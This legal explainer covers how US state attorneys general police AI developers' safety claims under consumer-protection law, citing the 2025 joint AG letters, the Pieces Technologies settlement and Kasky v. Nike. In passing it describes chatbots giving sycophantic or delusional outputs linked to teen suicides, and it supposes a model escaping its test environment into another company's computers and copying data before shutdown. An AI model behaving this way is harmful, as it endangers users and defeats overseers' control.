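# How US state attorneys general police AI developers' safety claims and concealed incidents

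## What state attorneys general can enforce, and what AI developers say about safety

Every US state has an attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Most of this work concerns ordinary products and frauds, but since 2024 AGs have also used their powers to police artificial intelligence, particularly what its developers tell people about its safety. They have relied mainly on decades-old consumer-protection laws, such as Florida's, which dates from 1973. In 2026, Florida and California both sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

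### The office and its powers

The National Association of Attorneys General, through which AGs coordinate, counts 56 in total, including those of the District of Columbia and five territories. Voters elect the AG in 43 states. Governors appoint the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislators choose theirs by secret ballot, and Tennessee's supreme court chooses that state's AG. Elected AGs are more likely to run for higher office afterwards, according to *Does Method Matter?* (2025), an article in the Albany Government Law Review. That gives them some reason to favour cases that voters will notice, though a pattern in careers is weak evidence of why a particular AG brings a particular case.

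An AG represents the state and its residents as a whole, not individuals. A parent whose child was harmed after using a chatbot can complain to the AG's office, and the complaint may help start an investigation, but the parent does not become the AG's client.

The main tool is the state's consumer-protection statute, a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Lawyers often call these laws UDAP statutes, for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices". California's is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17200* defines unfair competition to include "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", along with misleading advertising. The "or" in that phrase matters. As the California Court of Appeal explained in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about pelvic mesh implants, it creates three separate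 grounds for a suit:

- An "unlawful" practice is one that breaks some other law. The UCL borrows that law and lets the AG sue over the breach.
- An "unfair" practice can be illegal even if no other law forbids it.
- A "fraudulent" practice is one that is likely to deceive the public.

"Fraudulent" has a looser meaning under the UCL than elsewhere in the law. A plaintiff suing for ordinary fraud has to prove that the defendant lied knowingly or recklessly and that the plaintiff relied on the lie. Under the UCL, the AG has to show only that "members of the public are likely to be deceived", so even a literally true statement can be fraudulent. California's False Advertising Law also covers untrue or misleading statements that a business makes to draw the public into a transaction, if the business knew or should have known that they were misleading.

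Florida's wording is closer to that of most states. *501.204 Unlawful acts and practices*, in the Florida Statutes (2025), bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in the conduct of any trade or commerce", as well as "unconscionable" ones.

The two main prohibitions, on deception and unfairness, require different proof. Proving deception means showing that a company led people to believe something false. Unfairness is about harm, so a company can lose an unfairness case even if it said nothing. Under the federal test, which Congress wrote into law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

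According to the lawyers Conroy and Glover in *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Massachusetts was the first state to explain how its consumer protection law applies to AI. The state's attorney general did so in April 2024 in the *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*, which also covers state laws on discrimination and data security. The advisory assumes that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other product. It lists misrepresenting an AI system's reliability or safety as an unfair or deceptive practice, such as making untested claims that a system is free from bias or that bad actors cannot misuse it. The advisory is the attorney general's reading of the law, and a court could disagree with it.

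### How these suits differ from private and federal ones

Private plaintiffs generally have to prove more than AGs do. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* allows a private person to sue only after suffering an injury and losing money or property because of the unfair competition. The AG sues in the name of the people of California and has to show neither. The AG also does not have to produce a customer who read the statement and acted on it, because the test is what the public was likely to believe.

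This matters a lot for claims about AI safety. People who use a free chatbot have paid nothing for it, and very few subscribers are likely to have signed up because of a sentence deep in a technical safety report. A private suit over that sentence would probably fail because no one would qualify as a plaintiff. An AG could still sue, and could seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot get. The California Attorney General lists a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, in addition to an injunction (a court order to stop).

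The gap between what the AG and private plaintiffs can do is narrower in Florida. Under *501.211 Other individual remedies*, in the Florida Statutes (2025), anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can ask a court to declare the practice illegal and stop it, although only a person who has suffered a loss can recover damages. Under *501.207 Remedies of enforcing authority*, in the Florida Statutes (2023), Florida's AG can seek the same declaration and order, and can also sue for the actual damages of one or more consumers. The AG can therefore get an order to stop a practice without identifying an injured customer, but must prove loss to recover damages.

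The federal counterpart of the AGs is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a nationwide ban on unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. State and federal law are closely related. Florida's legislature told its courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts read section 5, and Massachusetts warns AI suppliers that breaking the FTC Act may also break state law. The enforcement powers differ more than the rules do. The FTC usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5 unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order, while California's AG can seek penalties in the first case. A developer that satisfies the FTC, or benefits from a change of priorities in Washington, can still face action from 56 AG offices, each with its own statute and most led by an elected AG.

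### What developers say, and to whom

In this report, a safety representation is any statement by a developer about its products' safety, its safety practices or its incidents. Developers make such statements in many places and to very different readers. When a company aims a statement at a particular group, California courts judge from that group's point of view whether the statement is misleading.

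Advertising and help pages reach the widest audience. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites many examples, including a page for parents about ChatGPT's parental controls, social media posts about teenagers' safety, and a company web page that describes safety as "core to our mission". Florida alleges that such messages misled families. Alongside them, the complaint cites claims about ability, such as a blog post saying that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on some data science tasks. The data science claim is easier to challenge because an AG can check it against test results, whereas it is hard to say what evidence would prove that safety is not core to a company's mission.

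Frontier AI frameworks, in which large developers set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, have a smaller and more expert readership. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two of the best known. Much of their content is conditional, such as a promise to put certain protections in place before releasing a model if it turns out to have a dangerous capability. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do so. A framework that is accurate when published can become misleading if the company stops following it but leaves it on its website.

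A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and their results. It contains some of the developer's most easily checked safety statements because it reports past facts, such as how a specific version scored on a specific test. Its most likely readers are researchers and business customers, but journalists report its findings to a wider audience.

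In May 2025 OpenAI published an incident report, "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", about an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. Reports like this are useful to the public but risky for the company, because AGs can quote them as admissions, and have done so, and because a report that leaves out the worst part of an incident can mislead more than silence would.

Investor filings fall mainly under securities law, which punishes false statements to people who buy shares or bonds. In a consumer case, an AG would most likely use them as evidence of what the company knew, for example by comparing a filing that warns investors about a danger with a statement telling parents that the product is safe.

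Promises to regulators can have the most legal force, although the fewest people read them. In Florida, a company can end an investigation by signing an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise about its future conduct. Signing it does not count as evidence that the company has already broken the law. But if the company later breaks the promise, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning it is enough to prove the case unless the company rebuts it.

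How far consumer law reaches beyond advertising is debatable. California's False Advertising Law covers statements that a business makes to induce a transaction, which easily includes a help page for a paid product. A developer could say that it wrote its framework for policymakers and that nobody buys a chatbot because of it. An AG could answer that companies read these documents when choosing an AI supplier, and that the UCL covers business practices in general, whether or not they involve an advertisement. The AG's argument looks stronger for system cards, which accompany a product on sale, than for frameworks.

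### Three kinds of wrong

People debating AI safety in public often conflate three complaints that the law treats separately. Suppose a developer announces that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release.

If a developer says it safety-tests every model but skips the tests for one, it has made a false statement about a safety practice. A state attorney general can bring a deception case over that statement whether or not the model ever hurt anyone.

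Suppose instead that the developer ran the tests, and that during one of them the model got out of its test environment and into another company's computers. If the developer tells nobody, its silence is not automatically illegal. To act, the AG needs either a law that required a report, as SB 53 does for some events, or an earlier statement that the silence turned into a half-truth, which is literally accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out.

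A developer could also run the tests, publish honest results and report every incident, and its model could still encourage a teenager to self-harm. The product would be unsafe, but the company would have said nothing false, so an AG who wanted to sue would have to argue that releasing it was unfair, that it was defective, or that it amounted to a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public.

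The third case is usually the hardest to win because the court has to decide how safe the product had to be. In the other two, the standard comes from the company's own statements or a reporting law. The categories sometimes overlap. The Massachusetts Attorney General lists supplying a defective AI system separately from misrepresenting its safety, but cites a state court ruling that poor performance is especially likely to be "unfair" or "deceptive" when ordinary users cannot detect the danger. Plaintiffs also have good reason to allege several wrongs at once. Florida's suit against OpenAI combines deception, unfairness and public nuisance, so a court could reject the state's claims about OpenAI's marketing and still rule against the company over the product.

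### The joint letters of 2025

The AGs wrote letters before they sued, and the first went only to Meta. In May 2025 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and colleagues, together representing 28 states, complained about reports that Meta's AI assistant exposed children to sexually explicit content and that the company had not warned parents. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids*, they asked whether Meta had removed safeguards on purpose to allow sexual role-play with minors. They gave the company until 10 June to answer.

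The first joint warning to the industry as a whole followed on 25 August, when the Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025) wrote to the chief executives of 13 AI businesses. The recipients included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and small makers of companion chatbots. The letter responded to a Reuters report on internal Meta documents that had approved AI assistants which "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The AGs of Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee, two Democrats and two Republicans, led the group. The attorneys general set no deadline and asked for no particular measures beyond putting children's safety first. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they wrote. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action and described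 it as a notification.

On 9 December, 42 State Attorneys General (2025) sent the same 13 businesses a much more detailed letter. Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and West Virginia led it. California signed the August letter but not this one. Of the 56 AGs, 52 signed at least one of the two letters; those of Guam, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin signed neither.

The December letter concerned two kinds of chatbot output as well as conversations with children. "Sycophantic" outputs are aimed at winning the user's approval, for instance by flattering them or feeding their anger. "Delusional" outputs are false or likely to mislead, and the AGs included those in which a chatbot poses as a living being. They linked such outputs to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The evidence in the letter was mostly untested in court and came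 mostly from press reports and an advocacy group's account of Character.AI conversations, although the AGs added that many of their own offices had received similar complaints.

The AGs then set out 16 safeguards and asked each company to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several concern the product itself: safety tests before release, a warning that stays on the screen where the user types, and recall procedures for models that a company cannot fix. Others concern how companies are run, such as keeping decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue and naming the executives responsible. A large share deal with disclosure. The AGs wanted companies to

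- log incidents publicly, with a timeline for responding to them (they suggested 24 hours for high-risk outputs);
- tell users directly if they had been exposed to harmful outputs;
- commit publicly to releasing safety test results before a launch;
- let outside researchers evaluate systems before release and publish what they find without the company's approval.

The attorneys general cited state laws on product warnings, defective products, unfair and deceptive practices, and children's online privacy, and added that some conversations might break criminal law. They said only that the companies "may" be in violation.

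Neither letter was a subpoena, and ignoring them broke no law, but they could still matter in court. A developer that received the December letter will find it harder to claim it didn't know its chatbot might feed a user's delusions, and under a law like California's False Advertising Law, what a company knew or should have known is part of the case. Agreeing to the safeguards would also have given the AGs new promises to hold a company to, which may be one reason for caution about agreeing in public. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026), an overview by lawyers who advise businesses on dealing with AGs, reports that the major AI companies had made no public statement about the December letter by late July 2026. The same was true of xAI, which had received a further letter in January from 35 AGs about sexual images made with its chatbot Grok. Any of these companies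 may have answered privately.

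## When a statement about AI safety is legally deceptive

An attorney general who accuses a developer of deception has to identify particular statements and prove four things about each: that the developer made a representation, that it did so in trade or commerce, that the representation was likely to mislead a reasonable person in its audience, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect the choices of the people who received it. The FTC uses nearly the same test. On 1 July 2026 it restated the test in a proposed policy statement on AI and said that AI products are not exempt, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026).

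### The elements of deception

A help page, a chart of test results or a reply to a journalist can count as a representation, just as an advertisement can. A chatbot's own words may count too. Faegre Drinker's *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a deceptive-practices claim against Character.AI go ahead. The claim was that the company had designed chatbots that misled a minor into believing they were real people. Silence can also count if it makes an earlier statement misleading.

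Trade or commerce is easy to show when a company describes a product it sells, but much harder to show for documents a developer wrote mainly for governments and researchers.

Whether a statement is likely to mislead depends on the overall impression it leaves, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline claim. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a study of how consumer law applies to AI, quotes the FTC's warning that "pro forma statements or disclaimers" may not cure a deceptive message. Many chatbots warn users that AI can make mistakes, but that warning would be a weak defence for a developer that made a specific false claim about how often its chatbot makes them.

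The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception gives AGs some help with materiality, because it presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. The presumption fits a statement to parents about protections against self-harm. It fits less well with a statement about how a developer supervises models inside its own laboratories, because the buyer's own safety is not at stake in the same way. For that kind of statement, an AG would want evidence that buyers cared, and would probably look for it in contracts, the security questionnaires corporate customers send suppliers, and the developer's sales presentations.

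### Intent and reliance in four states

California's "likely to be deceived" standard does not require proof of intent or reliance. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002) that any violation of the False Advertising Law also violates the Unfair Competition Law, so an honest but careless misstatement can violate both.

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law bans deceptive practices. The state's highest court held in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995) that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone. The conduct must also be directed at consumers, which could be a problem for a case about a document written for experts. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud in business without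 proving that the company intended to deceive or that anyone relied on what it said.

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act lists many examples of deceptive practices, such as claiming that a product has a quality it lacks. Texas courts ask whether a practice tends to deceive an ordinary person, even an ignorant or credulous one. Customers who sue for damages must show that they relied on the statement, but the attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on it. Intent matters for a few of the listed practices, including withholding known information to get a customer to buy.

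Florida's supreme court, in *PNR v. Beacon Property Management* (2003), adopted a test close to the FTC's, under which the practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The AG can get an order to stop the practice without proving intent or anyone's reliance. Civil penalties require a wilful violation, but a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

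So an attorney general in any of these states can win a deception case without an internal email in which someone admits to lying. Such an email would still help a great deal, particularly in seeking penalties or challenging promises.

### Five sample sentences

"Safety is core to our mission" is mostly puffery, praise too vague to prove true or false. An AG could try to disprove it with records showing that executives treated safety purely as a marketing theme, but the company would only need to point to its safety staff and budget. But if the statement appears on a page for parents beside a description of specific controls that don't work, a court reading the page as a whole could treat it as part of the deception.

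The statement "we believe this model is safe to release" is an opinion, but it can still mislead if the company doesn't believe it or lacks the basis a reader would assume. Here, a reader would assume that the company had tested the model and that its own safety team had not objected. The US Supreme Court reasoned along these lines about investor documents in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), and that reasoning extends fairly easily to statements about AI safety.

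"All internal tests are monitored" is a statement of fact, and the word "all" makes it risky because a single unmonitored test proves it false. An AG would have a stronger case on materiality if there were many. Similarly, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), a company that advertises "end-to-end encryption" without qualification, and does not provide it, is engaging in deception under FTC precedent. Technical terms are not treated more leniently than other claims. But "monitored" is a looser term than "encrypted", and the parties would dispute its meaning. A developer might mean that software scans a sample of the logs a week later, while a reader might picture someone able to step in during the test. The best evidence would be a list of test runs compared with the monitoring records for the same dates.

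"We will pause if a threshold is crossed" is a promise about the future, so it can't be false when made in the way a test result can. But it implies that the developer currently intends to keep it and has some means of doing so. If messages show that executives had already decided to release the model regardless, or if nobody was measuring the threshold, the promise was deceptive from the start. If the developer meant it and later changed its mind, an attorney general has a weak case over the original statement but a better one over the copy that stayed on the website afterwards.

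*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks these policies, reports that safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. That might persuade an AG to investigate, but it would not prove what a particular company intended when it wrote a promise. A clause reserving the right to revise the policy would make that intent even harder to prove.

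A claimed error rate, such as "fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers contains a serious error", is a statement of fact. To disprove it, an AG would need the raw test results, the rule for deciding which errors were serious, and an estimate of how many errors the reviewers missed. The AG could also argue that the company had no adequate basis for the number, which is easier to prove than the true rate.

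An accurate benchmark score can still mislead, because most readers take a test result as a description of the product. In August 2025 the FTC issued a final order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The AI Report's *AI Hype Meets Government Scrutiny* (2025) states that the detector's accuracy outside academic essays was about 53%, little better than guessing. A safety benchmark could mislead in the same way if a chatbot refused 99% of dangerous requests in single messages but far fewer in long conversations. An AG would want the results of every run, including those the developer chose not to publish. The AG would also want to check whether the test questions had leaked into the model's training data and whether the developer sold the same version it tested.

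### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Texas has already used its consumer-protection statute to challenge a company's claimed error rate. On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

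The dispute was about hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that a language model produces as if they were true. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same rate.

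Pieces had used other figures in an August 2023 press release, which gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" at the top and a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%" in the text (Pieces Technologies, 2023). As a proportion, .001 is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, whereas .001% is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower. The product may have improved that much over the following year, and the company was already predicting fewer than 1 error per million summaries. It also said it guaranteed its low rate by contract, which would have made it hard to argue that the number didn't matter to buyers.

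The state said its investigation had found the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. In its announcement, the state did not give its own estimate of the error rate or explain how investigators had checked the company's figures.

Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the parties filed in a Texas court in late August 2024, according to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. For five years the company had to

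- explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it;
- make no false or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, testing, monitoring or training data;
- disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse its products;
- tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks, limitations and harmful uses;
- answer the AG's written questions about compliance within 30 days.

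Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* sets out most of these terms, and Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) adds the deadline for answers. The settlement imposed no fine, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation.

*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, in The HIPAA Journal, reports that Pieces denied the state's allegations. The company said that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that this rate was the only subject of the agreement, and that the state's press release misrepresented what it had signed. It also said the agreement "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products". That is hard to reconcile with the terms Kelley Drye quotes, which require warnings about "harmful or potentially harmful uses", though a duty to warn is not a finding that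 anyone was in danger. Pieces made a better point when it said that the industry had no agreed way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries, since without one the company decides for itself what counts as "severe".

Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the figures were false, and the case sets no precedent. It is more useful as a guide to what an AG's staff will ask for. Kelley Drye suggests that the terms show what state enforcers may think their laws require of any generative AI company. The ban on misrepresenting testing and monitoring would fit a frontier developer almost unchanged. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* points out that the buyers were hospitals, not members of the public. Texas was therefore willing to use consumer law to protect expert customers, who are also among the most likely readers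 of a system card.

### How the denominator changes an error rate

An error rate is a count of errors divided by a count of something else, so a company can change the rate a lot by choosing what to divide by. Published data on a similar task show how much. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which doctors checked 450 AI-written clinical notes sentence by sentence. The notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences and rated 84 of those as major because they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

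| Errors counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 84 sentences with major hallucinations | 12,999 sentences | 0.65% |
| 191 sentences with any hallucination | 12,999 sentences | 1.47% |
| 84 sentences with major hallucinations | 450 notes | 18.7 per 100 notes |
| 191 sentences with any hallucination | 450 notes | 42.4 per 100 notes |

A company could correctly describe these notes as having a major hallucination rate of 0.65%, and a hospital could correctly describe them as having nearly one major hallucination for every five patients seen. The share of notes with a major hallucination could be lower than 18.7%, since some notes may have had several. The totals come from 18 versions of an experimental system, some much worse than others, so they don't describe any product on sale.

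The claim that Texas quoted, "<1 per 100,000", has no unit. By September 2024, Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, as in the company's 2023 forecast, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per sentence, and the summaries were about as long as the notes in the study, they would contain fewer than about 1,560.

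Proving a very low error rate also requires checking many outputs. When reviewers check a random sample and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size. To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes. An AG who doubts a very low claimed rate can therefore start by asking how many outputs the company checked and who checked them.

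### Whether a safety framework is commercial speech

If a frontier AI framework contains a false statement of fact, the developer could still argue that the First Amendment protects the document because it was written for policymakers and researchers as part of a public debate. If a court agreed, the AG's case would become much harder. A state can ban false commercial speech outright, but the Constitution protects some false statements in debates on public issues so that people aren't afraid to speak. The state may then have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

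*Kasky v. Nike* is the closest precedent in California. In 1996 and 1997, news reports alleged that workers making Nike shoes in Asia faced illegally low pay, physical and sexual abuse, and toxic chemicals. Nike answered in press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise a favourable report it had commissioned. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, as state law then allowed, alleging that many of Nike's statements were false. Two lower courts dismissed the case on free-speech grounds, but the California Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three.

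The majority looked at three things to decide whether the statements were commercial speech:

- The speaker must be someone engaged in commerce, or acting for such a person.
- The intended audience must be actual or potential customers, or people likely to influence them, such as reporters and reviewers.
- The content must be factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales.

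Nike met all three. The universities bought large quantities of sports shoes, and a Nike director had written to a newspaper that consumers "want to know they support companies with good products and practices". Statements about working conditions counted because many buyers care about them, even though those conditions aren't evidence of a shoe's quality. The statements also counted even though Nike was replying to critics in a public controversy. The majority held companies to a stricter standard than their critics because a company can easily check facts about its own business, and because it will keep talking to make money even if the law makes it more careful. Nike's opinions on globalisation remained fully protected.

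Justice Chin, joined by Justice Baxter, objected that the ruling put one side of a debate at a disadvantage, because Nike could be sued for an honest mistake about its factories while its critics could not. Chin also thought it artificial to separate Nike's facts from its opinions, since nobody could discuss the policy without discussing the factories.

Justice Brown's dissent is the more useful one for AI developers. Brown argued that a company's reputation is something it sells, so the majority's test would turn nearly everything a company says about itself into commercial speech. Because even true statements can be misleading under California law, a cautious company would publish less. Brown also cited *Gordon & Breach v. AIP* (1994), in which a federal court in New York fully protected articles that a nonprofit publisher printed about the value of its own scientific journals, and its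 press releases defending them. A developer could claim the same protection for a research paper reporting safety tests on its own model.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, as the Cato Institute recounts, and the parties then settled. The California Supreme Court's ruling still stands, but it does not bind courts in other states, and California courts don't apply it to everything a company says. In *Weather Group v. McDonald's USA* (2025), the state's Court of Appeal distinguished that ruling, noting that McDonald's had not made a statement about labour practices.

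A safety framework easily meets the first part of the test, because a company that sells access to its models is a commercial speaker. The framework's content has to be assessed sentence by sentence. "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" is a factual claim about the developer's operations, which the developer is in the best position to check. "Governments should license models like this one" is an opinion on policy.

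The main difficulty is the audience. The *Kasky* majority said that an advertisement aimed primarily at consumers can still be regulated even if the company also hoped to influence lawmakers. Many frameworks are aimed primarily at lawmakers and only secondarily at customers, and the court expressly left open what happens when a statement only partly meets the test. An AG would have to show that the developer meant customers to see the document or hear about it. Links from product pages would help, as would evidence that sales staff sent the framework to a bank or hospital that asked about safety. If the developer did use the framework to win business, the AG probably has the better argument under *Kasky*, at least for statements about what the company has already done. If only researchers and officials read it, the developer's argument is probably stronger. SB 53's publication requirement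 complicates both positions, because compelled speech raises separate constitutional questions.

Few scholars have asked directly whether customers, or AGs on their behalf, can enforce these commitments as consumer promises. An early piece from the law firm Kelley Drye, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, argued that the FTC could enforce the safety pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023, even though words like "prioritizing" gave the companies some leeway. More recent academic work mostly deals with related problems. *Algorithmic UDAP* applies deception law to false answers from chatbots, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that a company might deceive customers by quietly making its service worse.

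*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. On that view, a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could compare its conduct with a published standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. A safety commitment could therefore matter in a negligence case even if no customer ever saw it. Unlike a deception claim, however, a negligence claim generally succeeds only if someone has been hurt. Neither claim is likely to succeed if a developer breaks a commitment that customers never saw and nobody is hurt.

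## State cases over safety claims in tobacco, medical devices and energy

Before they turned to AI, state attorneys general brought deception cases against tobacco, energy and medical device companies. They settled with the big cigarette makers in 1998, lost at trial to ExxonMobil in 2019 and won a judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2020. In each case they could compare the company's public statements with its internal documents, but a court found deception only in the Johnson & Johnson case.

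### Tobacco and the 1998 settlement

In January 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer mounted, most of the large American cigarette companies published an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They wrote that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to fund research through a new industry committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1963 the general counsel of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that the company was selling nicotine, an addictive drug. The memo leaked in 1994, the same year that Brown & Williamson's chief executive and six others told a congressional committee that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

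Massachusetts sued tobacco companies in 1995. According to *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the state wanted to stop deceptive marketing, make the companies disclose their research on health and addiction, and recover what it had spent on smoking-related disease. More than 40 states eventually sued, relying partly on consumer-protection law.

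On 23 November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already made their own deals, as Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* notes. The companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over the first 25 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*, and the annual payments have no end date. They denied any wrongdoing. The full text, which the public can read in R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), also required them to

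- stop targeting people under 18 and stop using cartoons such as Joe Camel;
- take down their billboards within 150 days, and let states use the remaining leases for anti-smoking advertisements at the companies' expense;
- close three industry bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research;
- make no agreements with one another to suppress research into smoking and health;
- make no "material misrepresentation of fact" about the health effects of tobacco.

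The companies also had to put the documents they had produced in the states' lawsuits online, with a searchable index, and keep them there until June 2010. They had to add documents from new smoking cases within 45 days of producing them. They could withhold trade secrets and privileged papers, such as confidential legal advice. The settlement therefore created a public record of what the companies had known, which many settlements do not.

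In exchange, the states gave up their claims over past conduct, including past statements about health, and any future claims for the cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers could still sue, and the states could still seek court orders against new deception. Because the companies settled, the agreement did not establish that they had deceived anyone. In 2006, a federal judge found that they had, in a separate case brought by the US government.

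Smoking fell after the settlement, but how much of the fall the settlement caused is unclear. William Sorrell, a Vermont attorney general, called lower smoking rates perhaps its greatest benefit, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement*. Sorrell was not a neutral judge, because he had helped negotiate the settlement, and teenage smoking had peaked by about 1997, before the settlement. The companies raised prices to cover their payments, many states raised cigarette taxes, and a foundation created by the settlement ran anti-smoking campaigns. The settlement probably reduced smoking, but higher prices may have mattered more than the ban on false health claims.

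### Pelvic mesh: what Ethicon left out

California's case against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon went to judgment. Ethicon sold mesh implants for urinary incontinence and for prolapse, a condition in which pelvic organs slip out of place. The state sued in May 2016, and a judge heard the case without a jury over nine weeks in 2019.

Much of the case concerned the instructions packed with each device, which doctors used to learn about its risks. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, the California Court of Appeal upheld findings that these were misleading in several ways:

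- Until 2015, the instructions for the incontinence devices described the body's reaction to the mesh as "transitory" and leg pain as "transient", although the mesh could cause chronic reactions and chronic pain.
- The same instructions did not mention pain during sex or that the mesh could contract.
- Ethicon stated that tissue enzymes would not degrade or weaken the mesh. The trial judge found that the mesh does degrade and that the company had known this six years before it launched its first device.
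- From 2015, Ethicon warned that surgeons might need to remove the mesh, but not that removal might be impossible or might fail to end the symptoms.

The appeal court thought the last of these especially likely to deceive, because a doctor who read that mesh might need to be removed would assume a surgeon could remove it. The same problem could arise if an AI developer reported that it had shut down a misbehaving model but left out that the model had already copied data elsewhere.

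The brochures for patients had a similar flaw. In a 2008 brochure, Ethicon called its device "clinically proven, safe and effective" and referred readers to the attached product information for "a complete description of risks". The attached list left out nearly all of the most serious risks. Ethicon could have argued that the list was only a selection if it had not described it as complete.

Under California law, an omission is deceptive if it contradicts something the company has said or if the company had a duty to disclose the missing fact. Courts usually look for one of four circumstances:

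- The company owed the other person a special duty of loyalty.
- It alone knew the important facts.
- It actively concealed them.
- It disclosed some facts but suppressed others.

The trial judge found both active concealment and partial disclosure, and had plenty of internal evidence for both. A senior Ethicon medical executive testified that the company knew of the serious risks when it launched the products. In 2005 the company rejected a fuller warning proposed by one of its medical directors. Another of its doctors, Meng Chen, later wrote to colleagues that patients' experiences were "not 'transitory' at all" and suggested removing the word, but the company left it in. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medical regulator, warned about mesh complications in 2008, Ethicon told its sales staff not to raise the subject with doctors. After the FDA issued a stronger warning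 in 2011, Ethicon paid consultants to write an article disputing it.

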